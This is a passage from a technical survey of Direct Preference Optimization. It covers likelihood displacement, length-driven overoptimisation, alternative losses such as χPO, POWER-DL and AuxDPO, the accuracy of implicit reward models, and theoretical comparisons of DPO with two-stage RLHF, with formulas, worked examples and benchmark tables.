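Part of the reason is that very different policies can minimise the loss. For example, a prompt may have three possible answers, A, B and C, to which the reference policy gives equal probability. The data contain one label for A over B and another for B over A. The loss is lowest whenever A and B are equally likely, so a policy that splits its answers evenly between them scores no better than one that almost always writes C, which has no label, and gives A and B equal shares of the remaining probability. Real datasets cover a tiny part of all possible answers and leave many such gaps. DPO's loss does not change if the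 policy drifts towards C in this way, whereas the KL penalty in the two-stage method can resist the drift. In a small simulated task with a single preference pair, DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved a substantial share of the probability to sequences that were not in the data.

### Longer answers

Overoptimisation is most visible in the length of answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used two datasets in which the chosen answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones: 80 tokens against 76 in dialogue, and 38 against 35 in summaries. Yet a 2.8-billion-parameter model trained with DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. One dialogue run reached that length within the first tenth of an epoch. Its win rate also peaked at that point, and further training only increased the length and the distance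 from the reference policy.

Length explained 30–46% of the variation in the implicit reward on the policy's own answers, but little or none of it on the answers in the data. The model had apparently learned to give longer answers a slightly higher reward, and extended this pattern to answers far longer than any in the comparison data. Rafailov and colleagues later found that smaller models extrapolate more in this way.

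Park and colleagues' remedy subtracts α points from the reward for every token. Repeating DPO's derivation with this reward gives

loss = −log σ( margin + α(|chosen| − |rejected|) )

With α at 0.01, a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens longer than the rejected one starts training with a weight of 0.38 instead of 0.50, and a pair whose chosen answer is 50 tokens shorter starts with 0.62. The model therefore learns less from pairs in which length might explain the preference. In dialogue and summarisation, this correction brought answer lengths back near those of the fine-tuned model without a significant change in win rate. The corrected models' win rates were up to 20 points higher in dialogue and up to 15 points higher in summarisation than those of ordinary DPO models that wrote equally short answers because of a high β. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024)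 changes how the loss counts the likelihood of long answers, and reports answers 10–40% shorter and better performance.

A policy can exploit more than length, though. When Rafailov and colleagues tried Park's length correction, win rates still rose and then fell, and the decline may even have been worse than without it.

### Protecting the chosen answer

The simplest remedy for displacement is to add a supervised term, −λ log π(chosen|x), to the loss. SLiC-HF and ORPO each use a version of this. In the example at the start of this section, DPO's loss fell by 0.51 because the rejected answer's log-probability fell far more than the chosen answer's. The chosen answer's log-probability fell from −10 to −14, which would increase the supervised term by 4λ, so the total loss would rise if λ were above about 0.13. In the refusal experiment, adding the supervised term stopped the refusal rate from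 falling.

Filtering the data worked better there. When Razin and colleagues kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-corrected CHES scores, the refusal rate rose well above its starting point. Keeping up to 15% worked about as well, but with more than that the refusal rate dropped again. Filtering therefore meant discarding at least 85% of the data, which is acceptable when a model can easily generate more pairs, but much less so when people have to label them.

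*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (2026) argues for keeping difficult pairs in training. Its method, MixDPO, keeps them and builds on curriculum learning, which introduces examples in order of difficulty. With Llama-3-8B and UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset, MixDPO did better than DPO with a supervised term and than DPOP, another loss designed to keep the chosen answer's probability from falling. That test measured general chat quality, so it doesn't contradict the refusal result, where training on pairs of similar answers was clearly harmful.

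Ren and Sutherland propose fine-tuning on the rejected answers as well as the chosen ones, then running DPO as usual. The fine-tuning makes the rejected answers likely enough that pushing them down squeezes the other answers less. Before DPO, the resulting model did slightly worse than the baseline, winning 47% of comparisons. After four epochs of DPO, it won 69% with ChatGPT as judge and 60% with Claude 3. After six epochs, its win rate with Claude 3 as judge had fallen to 54%, so the size of the gain is uncertain.

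Other methods change the balance between the two pushes. *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems* (2026) weakens the push on the rejected answer and reports much less squeezing. *ACPO* (2026), which works with image-and-text models, holds the chosen answer's reward steady, so that most of the change is in the rejected answer's reward. It reports that under plain DPO, the chosen answers' implicit reward rose early and then sank to about +2, while the rejected answers' fell to −25. A reward of +2 still means that the chosen answers were more probable than under the reference policy, so this problem was milder than the drops in probability that Razin and colleagues saw.

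### Stronger penalties

Another approach changes the penalty itself. The KL penalty grows only with the logarithm of π/π_ref, so making an answer 1,000 times as probable costs just 6.9β. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, add a penalty based on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence, which grows with the ratio itself and would charge 1,000β. Their method, χPO, needs one change to DPO's code. Wherever the loss has log(π/π_ref), χPO has

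φ(π/π_ref), where φ(z) = z + log z

and it also clips extreme margins. If rewards range from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the best policy under the KL penalty can make an answer up to about 22,000 times as probable as before. Under the combined penalty the limit is roughly 11 times.

One of their examples shows why this helps. A prompt has four possible answers:

| Answer | Reference probability | True reward | Learned reward | DPO | χPO |
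|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.72 |
| Good but rare | 0.05 | 1 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Bad and rare | 0.05 | 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Common but poor | 0.40 | 0 | 0 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

With only ten comparisons, the data may well contain neither of the rare answers, and the learner can easily confuse them. The last two columns give the resulting policies at β = 0.1. DPO puts nearly all the probability on an answer that is not in the data. Its average true reward is 0.03, compared with 0.30 for the reference policy and 0.36 for χPO. DPO also lowers the probability of the safe answer, which is in the data, from 50% to 6%, so the example shows displacement too.

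Raising β to 0.5 would lift DPO to 0.33 here, but Huang and colleagues construct a harder case in which no β works well and adding a supervised term does not help. They also prove that χPO can compete with any policy whose answers the data cover well, even if the data cover other policies badly. DPO has no such guarantee. The proof assumes that the Bradley–Terry model holds, that the network can express the best policy, and that the answers in the data came from the reference policy.

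The last assumption may matter a good deal in practice. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) compared many of these methods on 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models, using either answers from other sources or ones the starting model wrote. The figures are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2.

| Method | HelpSteer2, existing answers | UltraFeedback, existing answers | HelpSteer2, own answers | UltraFeedback, own answers |
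|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 8.0% | 4.8% | 33.4% | 33.4% |
| DPO | 18.5% | 22.5% | 40.9% | 44.2% |
| DPO with supervised term | 18.3% | 19.1% | 39.9% | 46.0% |
| DPO with Park's length correction | 11.0% | 18.7% | 33.7% | 44.1% |
| χPO | 11.1% | 13.2% | 42.1% | 44.3% |
| POWER-DL | 31.5% | 27.0% | 47.2% | 49.0% |

χPO was far behind DPO on existing answers and level or slightly ahead on the model's own, as its theory would suggest, although the two setups also used different starting models. The supervised term and the length correction rarely helped. Neither is a general way to improve a chatbot, whatever it does for the specific fault it targets.

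POWER-DL, the method that Rashidinejad and Tian propose, addresses two problems caused by chance in sparse data. A poor answer may win its only comparison, and a good answer may lose its only one. Both must happen often, since the worse answer wins 27% of the time when the true reward gap is 1. To handle the first problem, the method scores answers by average log-probability per token, much as SimPO does, and adds a supervised term. To handle the second, it changes the labels during training. Each label starts at full strength and gradually moves towards the value at which its pair would stop changing the model. In the simplified setting that Rashidinejad and Tian analyse, the model still learns the observed preference between answers that are compared often, while rare comparisons lose their influence before they change the model much.

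POWER-DL had the highest score in every column. It also matched or improved on the starting model's results in school-level maths, where SimPO sometimes scored much lower than the starting model. POWER-DL's designers ran these tests themselves. χPO beat it by one point on Arena-Hard in one of the four setups.

*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) proves that a penalty that averages a function f of the ratio t = π/π_ref can resist displacement only if f is lowest at t = 1 or above. The usual function for the KL divergence, t log t, is lowest at t ≈ 0.37, so it fails this condition. SquaredPO, a new loss that meets it, matched DPO on standard benchmarks, caused less displacement and degraded much less under long training. However, the main experiments used only one model and one dataset, and the condition has not been proved sufficient.

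## How well the implicit reward judges answers

A policy trained with DPO can also judge answers. Given a prompt and two answers that were not in the training data, we compute the implicit reward of each answer and predict that people will prefer the one with the higher reward. The judge's *accuracy* is the share of labelled pairs it ranks correctly, and guessing gives 50%. In theory, a policy can judge as well as any reward model, because every reward has an equivalent that some policy can express. But this result doesn't cover how a network trained on a limited set of pairs will score new answers.

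*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (Lin, Seto and colleagues, 2024) compares implicit and explicit reward models trained on the same preference datasets, starting from three open chatbots with 2 to 7 billion parameters. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, the explicit model was more accurate in 52% of the runs, so neither kind had an advantage. On other datasets, the explicit model was more accurate in over 90% of the runs, though by a modest 3 percentage points on average and 7 at most. This gap appeared both when only the prompts changed, from Reddit posts to news articles, and when only the answers changed, because a different model wrote them.

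An explicit reward model also did better on a more recent benchmark, *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026). Each prompt in it calls for a particular style, such as a precise legal definition or an explanation for teenagers, so an answer that suits one prompt is wrong for another. An explicit reward model from the Tulu 3 family ranked 62.7% of the answer pairs correctly, compared with 55.4% for the implicit reward of a Tulu 3 DPO model with the same base. The two may have been trained on different data, though, so it is hard to attribute the gap to the implicit reward itself.

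### A test with paraphrases

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares explicit and implicit reward models that differ only in the last step. Both start from the same network and train on the same pairs with the same Bradley–Terry loss. The explicit model multiplies the network's hidden vector for the prompt and the whole answer by a learned vector to get one number. The implicit model computes its reward from the probabilities of the answer's tokens.

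In one experiment, the prompts asked whether the model agreed with a statement. The researchers wrote four agreeing answers, such as "A truthful reply is yes", and four disagreeing ones, such as "My judgement: no", and always marked agreement as better. They then tested the models on paraphrases like "My response would be certainly" and "I lean toward nope". With the original wording, both kinds of model ranked every pair correctly, even for statements they had not seen. With the paraphrases, the explicit model was still right every time, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time, far worse than guessing. Training it to score "yes" above "no" had also led it to score "nope" above "certainly".

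To find the cause, Razin and colleagues work out how one training step on a preference pair changes the reward of some other answer y′, assuming for simplicity that the hidden vectors stay fixed. For the explicit model,

change in r(y′) = η · w · ⟨h(y′), h(chosen) − h(rejected)⟩

where η is the learning rate, w is the pair's weight, h is the hidden vector for a prompt and answer, and the angle brackets are an inner product. The reward of y′ rises if its hidden vector is more like the chosen answer's than the rejected one's. Its exact words matter only through that vector. Language models give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings, so a paraphrase of the chosen answer gains too.

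For the implicit reward, the change is a sum over every pairing of a token a in y′ with a token b in the chosen answer, minus the same sum for the rejected answer. Each term is the inner product of the hidden vectors just before the two tokens, times a coefficient:

ρ = [1 if a and b are the same token, otherwise 0] − P(a in b's place) − P(b in a's place) + overlap

The overlap measures how closely the model's predictions for the two places agree. When the tokens are the same, ρ is positive, and the implicit reward behaves much like the explicit one. When they differ, ρ can be negative, most likely when each token would fit well in the other's place. Synonyms fit this description, so raising the implicit reward for "yes" can lower it for "certainly", and lowering it for "no" can raise it for "nope".

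The problem is simplest with one-word answers. Suppose a model answers Yes 50% of the time, Certainly 20%, No 20% and Nope 10%. A training step that favours Yes over No raises the score of Yes by 1, lowers the score of No by 1, and leaves the other two alone. After rescaling, Certainly has 11.5% and Nope 5.8%. Both have shrunk by the same factor, so their implicit rewards are still equal. Razin and colleagues prove that with one-token answers and fixed hidden vectors, the implicit reward's accuracy on words missing from the training data stays at 50% throughout training. An explicit model can be much more accurate if the hidden vectors separate good answers from bad ones. In the experiment, the words also came after different openings, so the probabilities of Certainly and Nope did not have to change by the same factor, and accuracy could fall below 50%.

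The proof makes strong assumptions, but the experiments did not rely on them, because training could change every parameter. Razin and colleagues also tested two other possible causes of the implicit reward's weakness on chat data. An explicit model that averages the hidden vectors of all the tokens and an implicit reward with no reference policy both showed the same pattern as the standard versions. A third kind of judge, which asks the language model whether an answer is correct and uses the probability of "Yes" as the reward, also fit the pattern and did about as well on paraphrases as the explicit model. The weakness seems to come from scoring an answer by the probability of its own words.

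### Chat, mathematics and code

The results are less one-sided on real answers, which vary much more than those in the agreement test. Razin and colleagues trained both kinds of reward model from six open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. The training data were either 2,000 chat pairs from UltraFeedback or 1,000 pairs of right and wrong solutions from RewardMATH, a mathematics dataset. The tests included chat answers that GPT-4.1 had paraphrased or translated, and the maths and code parts of RewardBench, a public benchmark for reward models. The table gives average accuracy in per cent.

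| Test pairs | Explicit, trained on chat | Implicit, trained on chat | Explicit, trained on maths | Implicit, trained on maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 75.2 | 64.6 | 48.7 | 47.5 |
| Chat, paraphrased | 68.7 | 57.9 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| Chat, in French | 64.5 | 61.6 | 48.4 | 47.5 |
| Chat, in Spanish | 66.2 | 61.2 | 48.5 | 46.2 |
| Maths (RewardMATH) | 59.4 | 59.3 | 97.1 | 97.2 |
| Maths (RewardBench) | 51.3 | 73.7 | 98.8 | 51.5 |
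| Code (RewardBench) | 75.4 | 83.0 | 60.4 | 74.0 |

After training on chat, the explicit reward beat the implicit one on every chat test, by almost 11 points on both the original and the paraphrased answers. On code, the implicit reward did better regardless of the training data. On RewardBench's maths pairs, the implicit reward won by 22 points after training on chat. After training on maths, it scored 97% on RewardMATH but did no better than chance on RewardBench's maths pairs, where the explicit model was almost perfect. Presumably it had learned the wording of RewardMATH's solutions.

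Razin and colleagues don't explain why the implicit reward does better on some unfamiliar subjects, and the reason is still unknown. Their results also differ from those of Lin and colleagues, who found no gap on familiar data. The small training set may explain the difference, because even test answers from the same source will contain a lot of wording that is new to a model trained on only 2,000 pairs.

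### Recognising answers that the model can't write

One plausible explanation for the gap was that recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and a policy has to learn both. Razin and colleagues tested this explanation using *Hamiltonian cycles*, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network.

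Researchers trained Pythia-1B on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route marked as chosen and one invalid route marked as rejected. On 200 new networks, the implicit reward was higher for the valid route 99.3% of the time, compared with 98.0% for the explicit reward model. When the same policy generated routes itself, with one attempt per network, it produced no valid routes, even for the networks it had trained on.

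This is possible because the implicit reward measures how much an answer's probability has grown, and an answer can become much more probable and still be very rare. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit reward can put every correct answer ahead of every wrong one by a margin δ while the total probability of correct answers grows by a factor of at most exp(δ/β). With β at 0.01 and δ at 0.1, that factor is about 22,000. A model that began with a one-in-a-billion chance of giving a correct answer would then have a chance of at most about one in 45,000.

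The experiment is therefore evidence against the idea that implicit rewards judge poorly because the policy must also learn to generate. It measured only how accurately they judge, so the difficulty of generating may still affect how good the trained policies are.

### From a score for the answer to a score for each token

So far the implicit reward has been a single number for a whole answer. But an answer's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the implicit reward splits in the same way:

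β log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) = Σ β log( π(token | text so far) / π_ref(token | text so far) )

Anyone can write down this sum. It is less obvious that its parts mean anything, because people judged only whole answers. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, work out their meaning by treating text as a control task. The state s is the prompt plus the tokens so far, the action a is the next token, and the next state s′ is the same text with that token added. For the best policy under the KL penalty, they show that

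β log( π*(a|s) / π_ref(a|s) ) = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

where V* is the value of a state under that policy, with the penalty counted. A token's score is thus its immediate reward plus the change it makes to the answer's prospects, which is its advantage. If the only reward comes at the end, a token that introduces an error should get a low score at once, and later tokens that follow sensibly from it should score near zero. When the scores are added up, each value in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus. What remains is the total reward minus the value of the prompt, which is the old constant β log Z(x) and cancels between two answers as before. DPO's loss doesn't change at all.

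Rafailov and colleagues offer some evidence that training finds sensible scores. They took a correct summary of a Reddit post about a job offer and introduced two errors, changing the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level position to a management one. The DPO model's token scores singled out both errors and changed little elsewhere. This is encouraging, but they give only a handful of examples and no measured accuracy. They also cite DPO models' good results on the reasoning part of RewardBench.

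The token scores also give a reason to search for probable answers, because the most probable text under a DPO policy is the text with the most reward after the penalty. Rafailov and colleagues tried *beam search*, which extends several promising partial answers side by side. Keeping five of them raised the win rates of their summarisers by 10–15%. With more than five, the summaries became very long and the win rates fell, which is a familiar sign of overoptimisation.

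### Rewards for each step of a solution

Scores for parts of an answer are most useful in mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a long solution. A *process reward model* scores each step, but training one normally requires a label for each step. Math-Shepherd gets these labels automatically by having a model finish the solution several times from every step and checking how often the result is right, which takes a lot of computing.

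Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, avoid this by training an implicit reward on whole solutions and then reading off the scores of the steps. Their labels come from checking final answers against known ones, so no human preferences are involved. They prove that the token scores up to any point add up to

β log E[ exp(r(y)/β) ]

where r(y) is the implicit reward of a complete solution and the average E runs over the ways the reference policy might finish it. This is a kind of average of the possible outcomes, tilted towards the best ones. Suppose the reward is 1 for a right solution and 0 for a wrong one. With β at 0.05, the value the team used, a partial solution that the reference policy would finish correctly half the time scores 0.97, and one that it would finish correctly 1% of the time scores 0.77. A larger β brings the scores closer to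 the ordinary averages, 0.5 and 0.01. The formula holds exactly, but for the *learned* reward, so a model that misjudges whole solutions will misjudge their steps too.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method with best-of-N sampling. Three language models each generated N solutions (4, 16 or 64) to each competition problem from the MATH dataset, and the reward model picked the solution whose worst step scored highest. The table gives the share of problems solved, averaged over the three language models and the values of N.

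| How the solution was picked | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| No selection, one solution | 39.1% |
| Untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, by probability alone | 45.8% |
| Math-Shepherd, same training data | 47.8% |
| Implicit reward, KTO loss | 45.7% |
| Implicit reward, right-or-wrong loss on single solutions | 48.4% |
| Implicit reward, DPO loss | 50.4% |

The DPO version did best, and Math-Shepherd took at least 38 times as much computing as the implicit version that used the least. Before any reward training, however, the model's own probabilities already picked answers much better than chance, which accounted for more than half of the gain over no selection. Further training on Math-Shepherd's step labels brought no improvement, though those labels are noisy.

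As with the Hamiltonian cycles, learning to judge answers well did not make the model good at solving the problems. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct solved 45.2% of them before this training and 25.8% after the DPO version. Only the KTO version, which was the worst at judging answers, solved more than before (46.6%).

PRIME (Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards) keeps the two jobs in separate networks and trains both at once. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, start the policy and the judge as copies of the same fine-tuned model. Each round then goes as follows:

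1. The policy writes four solutions to each problem, and a program checks the final answers or runs the code.
2. The judge learns from these results to give right solutions a high implicit reward and wrong ones a low one.
3. The policy trains on the judge's token scores together with the program's verdict, with PPO's limit on each update.

The judge is trained only on verdicts the program has already given, so it can keep learning from the policy's latest answers, which helps prevent overoptimisation. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PRIME averaged 41.0% on seven maths and coding benchmarks after 240 steps, compared with 36.9% for reinforcement learning on the verdicts alone and 28.8% for the starting model. It also reached the same training reward with 2.5 times fewer samples.

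These gains depend on having a program that can check the answer, which is missing for most of the qualities that people judge by preference. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that adding up many imperfect scores also accumulates their errors, and that a policy can learn to write the kind of step that the judge overrates.

### A model that labels its own data

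A DPO model can also use its implicit reward to make new preference pairs, without new labels from people or outside models. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) have the model write 16 answers to each prompt. They mark the answer with the highest implicit reward as chosen and the one with the lowest as rejected, then run DPO again on these pairs. The current policy then becomes the next reference policy, and the cycle repeats.

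The plain version hardly worked, because the implicit reward favours long answers. The chosen answers averaged 1,031 characters more than the rejected ones. Chen and colleagues therefore add a length penalty like Park and colleagues' when labelling the pairs, and set it so that chosen and rejected answers have about the same average length. They also mix in pairs from the original dataset so that the model doesn't just reinforce its own mistakes. In their best setting, these pairs make up half of the training data. On AlpacaEval 2, two rounds raised the length-corrected win rate of Zephyr-7B from 12.7% to 20.7%, and that of a Llama-3-8B DPO model from 18.2% to 27.6%. Two more rounds on the original pairs alone cut Zephyr's win rate to about 5% and raised Llama's to between 21% and 23%.

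Chen and colleagues compared the implicit reward with an explicit reward model trained on the same data. On 500 pairs of answers that the policy had written, the implicit reward agreed with GPT-4o's choices 69.8% of the time and the explicit model 62.4%. An explicit model trained on about nine times as much data reached 65.6%.

Lin and colleagues got the opposite result when they used each kind of reward to label new answers from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model. The model's win rate was 10.1% after one round of DPO. Two more rounds raised it to 13.9% with labels from an explicit reward model, but only to 11.1% with labels from the model's own implicit reward. The prompts may explain why the two teams' results differ. Chen's team reused prompts from the original preference data, whereas Lin's used new ones, and unfamiliar prompts are one of the conditions in which Lin's team had found implicit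 rewards to be weaker. Lin's team also didn't correct the labels for length.

Even in the more favourable experiments, the improvement soon stopped. Chen and colleagues saw no further gains after three rounds, and they warn that the process can collapse if the first round of DPO produces a poor judge.

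## When the direct and two-stage methods give different policies

If the policy could be any distribution at all, DPO would reach the same policy as the two-stage method, but no real network is that flexible. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, prove that the two methods can still agree when both networks are limited. Their theorem needs three conditions:

- The reward model can express exactly the rewards that the policy can express as implicit rewards.
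- Each stage of training finds the exact optimum.
- The policy network can represent the policy that would have the lowest DPO loss if nothing limited it.

RLHF and DPO fit the same labels with the same loss, so if they search the same set of rewards, they arrive at the same one. The second stage of RLHF then searches for the best policy for that reward, which DPO has already found. This holds regardless of how many pairs there are or which answers they contain. A reward model could then only lose information about people's preferences, because all of that information comes from the labels, and sampling more answers from the policy adds no human judgements.

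Two later papers deny the equivalence, but neither really conflicts with this theorem. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026) points out that some policies minimise DPO's loss but would never be produced by the two-stage method. That can happen when some answers have no labels, but a fully flexible reward model could also give those answers any score. Yang and colleagues prove that when their condition fails, the best policy for the true reward doesn't minimise DPO's loss. But their proof gives each pair one fixed label, and a reward model fitted to the same labels would also overshoot the true reward.

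The first condition is the one that most obviously fails in practice. Developers usually build the reward model and the policy from the same kind of network, but the reward model only has to score a finished answer, while the policy has to give a probability to every token. The two models can also differ in size, as in InstructGPT, where the largest policy had 175 billion parameters and the reward model had 6 billion.

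### What happens when a network is too limited

Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, study what happens when one or both networks are misspecified, meaning that no parameter setting gives the true reward or the best policy. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, and they measure a policy by its average true reward minus the KL penalty.

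| What the networks can express | Which method does better |
|---|---|
| The true reward and the best policy | Neither: both reach the best policy |
| The true reward only | Two-stage, or a tie |
| The best policy only | DPO, or a tie |
| Neither one | A tie if both networks express the same rewards; otherwise it varies |

A small example covers the middle two rows. A prompt has three possible answers, A, B and C, with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0. The reference policy gives each a probability of one third, and labellers compare every pair equally often. Suppose the policy network always makes C's log-probability the average of A's and B's. It can then make C unlikely only by favouring A over B, or B over A.

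DPO does not change this policy. If the policy favoured A, it would predict the choices between A and C better, but it would predict those between B and C worse and wrongly predict that people prefer A to B. Whatever β is, the loss is lowest when all three answers are equally likely, so the average reward stays at 0.67. A two-stage trainer with the correct rewards does improve the policy. When β is 0.1, the best available policy gives A almost every time, or B almost every time. Its average reward is nearly 1, or 0.89 after subtracting the penalty.

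If the constraint is instead on the reward model, so that C's score is always the average of A's and B's, then by the same reasoning the reward model gives all three answers the same score. The second stage has no reward differences to optimise, so it returns the reference policy. DPO, whose policy is now unconstrained, splits its answers evenly between A and B and scores 0.96 after the penalty.

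When both networks are limited in different ways, which method does better depends partly on luck. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, the policy has the quirk and the reward model can express only a single reward function, which wrongly ranks A above C and C above B. Training on this reward gives A 67% of the time, C 24% and B 9%. This policy scores 0.73, compared with 0.67 for DPO, because favouring A happens to make C less likely. They also construct a case to prove that a more flexible reward model can lead to a worse policy than DPO's, but the difference, calculated from their numbers, is less than 0.00001.

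Collecting new preference pairs during training doesn't always help. Shi and colleagues found numerically that online DPO, which draws its pairs from the current policy, can end at the same poor policy as ordinary DPO if only the policy network is limited. If the policy and reward networks have the same limits, online DPO can beat both ordinary DPO and the two-stage method.

Shi and colleagues think that in real language models, the policy is more likely than the reward model to be the limited one when the two networks are the same size. To choose the next token well, a policy has to account for how the reference model would probably finish the answer. Its target therefore depends on both the reward and the reference model's behavior, which makes it harder to represent than the reward alone.

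The experiments tested these cases on GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters), with three runs each and an existing harmlessness scorer as the true reward. The limited policy had the first half of its layers frozen. In the limited reward model, only the last layer block and the output layer were trained. The two-stage method did better than online DPO when only the policy was limited, and worse when only the reward model was. It also did worse when both were limited, probably because the reward model had much less freedom than the policy. These results match the theory, but the two-stage method used the harmlessness scorer itself in the limited-policy test, so that test didn't include any errors from learning a reward.

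Shi and colleagues also cite the 2023 film-review experiment, in which DPO beat PPO, as an example of the effect of a weak reward model. That seems doubtful, since DPO also beat PPO when PPO used the true reward.

### How uneven comparisons can mislead DPO

In the example above, DPO merely failed to improve the policy. It can also make the policy worse, even with unlimited data and no labelling errors, as *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* shows with another three-answer case. This time the true rewards of A, B and C are 1, 2 and 0, so B is the best answer. The policy has a single adjustable number θ, and its probabilities are proportional to

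e^θ for A, e^(−θ) for B, and 1 for C

The reference policy has θ = 0, which makes the answers equally likely and gives an average reward of 1. Raising θ makes A more likely and B less likely, so a good trainer should lower it.

Suppose nearly all the comparisons are between A and C. The difference between their implicit rewards is βθ, and the true difference is 1, so DPO matches people's choices by setting θ to 1/β. If β is 10, θ is 0.1. The prediction for A and C is then perfect, but the probability of B, the best answer, falls from 33.3% to 30.1%, and the average reward drops to 0.97. This is worse than ordinary likelihood displacement, because the best answer loses probability even though a worse one gains it.

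The two-stage method gets the direction right. If its reward model has learned the rewards 1, 2 and 0, the second stage has to maximise the average reward minus 10 times the KL divergence. For small θ, this is approximately

1 − θ/3 − 10 · θ²/3

which is highest at θ = −0.05. B's probability rises to 35.0% and the average reward to 1.02. A perfectly learned reward can never lead to a lower average reward than the reference policy's, whatever the policy's limits. Staying at the reference policy costs no penalty, so the second stage would only move away from it for more reward.

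DPO's result depends heavily on which pairs the labellers saw. The table gives the outcome for several cases, all with β = 10.

| Method and most common comparison | θ | Average reward | After the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, A and C | 0.10 | 0.97 | 0.94 |
| DPO, B and C | −0.20 | 1.07 | 0.94 |
| DPO, A and B | −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |
| DPO, all pairs equally | −0.04 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Two-stage | −0.05 | 1.02 | 1.01 |

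When most comparisons are between B and C, DPO moves in the right direction but goes four times too far, and the penalty outweighs the extra reward. With balanced comparisons, it comes very close to the best θ. In general, DPO picks the reward, among those the policy can express, that best predicts people's choices, and each pair counts as often as it appears in the data. If the policy can express the true reward, every prediction can be right at once and the counts don't matter. Otherwise the policy has to get some pairs wrong, and which ones depends on the counts.

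The second stage of RLHF instead weights each answer by how often the policy gives it. This helps only because the reward model is more flexible than the policy. A reward model that could express only rewards of the form t, −t, 0 would learn 1, −1, 0 from the comparisons of A and C, and the second stage would set θ to 0.1, as DPO did. The reward model also needs enough comparisons involving B to learn that B is good. Nearly all the comparisons in this example leave B out, but with unlimited data, the small fraction that include it is enough.

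### AuxDPO

*Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* proposes a repair called AuxDPO, which gives every answer in the data an extra adjustable number, δ. Training adds δ to the answer's implicit reward, so that the policy no longer has to explain every label by itself:

loss = −log σ( margin + δ(chosen) − δ(rejected) ) + λ ‖ average of δ(y) · ∇ log π_ref(y|x) ‖²

Without the last term, the δ values could explain all the labels, and the policy would learn nothing. The last term restricts the δ values to the part of the reward that doesn't affect the best policy, at least for small changes from the reference policy.

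In the example, this restriction means that A and B must have the same δ. Changing θ slightly moves probability between A and B and leaves C almost alone, so an equal bonus for A and B gives no reason to change θ. The true rewards then split in only one way (if C's δ is zero):

(1, 2, 0) = (−0.5, 0.5, 0) + (1.5, 1.5, 0)

The policy can express the first part by setting βθ to −0.5, and the δ values account for the second. With β at 10, θ is −0.05, the same as in the two-stage method, and this time the result doesn't depend on which pairs are most common.

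For a large model, applying the restriction exactly would require the reference model's gradient for every answer in the dataset at once. AuxDPO therefore applies it approximately within each batch and uses another term to stop the δ values from shrinking to zero. The method adds only two numbers per preference pair, which is very little compared with the size of the model, but computing the reference model's gradients takes extra computation.

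The main test used Llama-3.1-8B and MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions with ten options each. One group of models was trained on UltraFeedback, the general chat dataset, and another on pairs of right and wrong answers from MMLU-Pro, with a fifth of the MMLU-Pro data held back for testing. The table gives the percentage of questions answered correctly.

| Method | Trained on UltraFeedback | Trained on MMLU-Pro |
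|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 25.4 | 25.4 |
| DPO | 27.1 | 46.6 |
| IPO | 31.7 | 47.2 |
| DPOP | 32.6 | 48.3 |
| AuxDPO | 39.3 | 52.0 |

AuxDPO also beat DPO in every test with two smaller models, although IPO did slightly better than AuxDPO in one test. AuxDPO's advantage over DPO was large when only the last layer block was trainable, where misspecification should be worst.

The explanation given for why AuxDPO works is less certain. The derivation assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to the reference policy, but the best β in practice is often 0.1 or far lower. The extra numbers might also help by absorbing the effect of wrong labels. The experiments include no two-stage method, so they can't show whether AuxDPO reaches the policy it was designed to imitate.

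### Learning from limited data

So far we have assumed unlimited data. With a finite number of comparisons, the two methods can give different policies even if both networks can express the right answer, because one method's target may take more data to learn than the other's.

Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2024), in *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization*, analyse a simple setting where rewards range from 0 to 1. The reward is a weighted sum of d_R known features of the answer, and the policy's log-probabilities are a weighted sum of d_P features, apart from the rescaling that makes them add up to 1. With n comparisons, the reward lost through estimation error is of the order of

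- √(d_R / n) for the two-stage method
- d_P / (βn) for DPO

leaving out constants and a further loss that both methods incur because the KL penalty holds the policy back. Suppose there are 4,000 features of each kind and β is 0.1. With 64,000 comparisons, the formulas give 0.25 for the two-stage method and 0.63 for DPO. With 1.6 million they give 0.05 and 0.025, so DPO has overtaken it.

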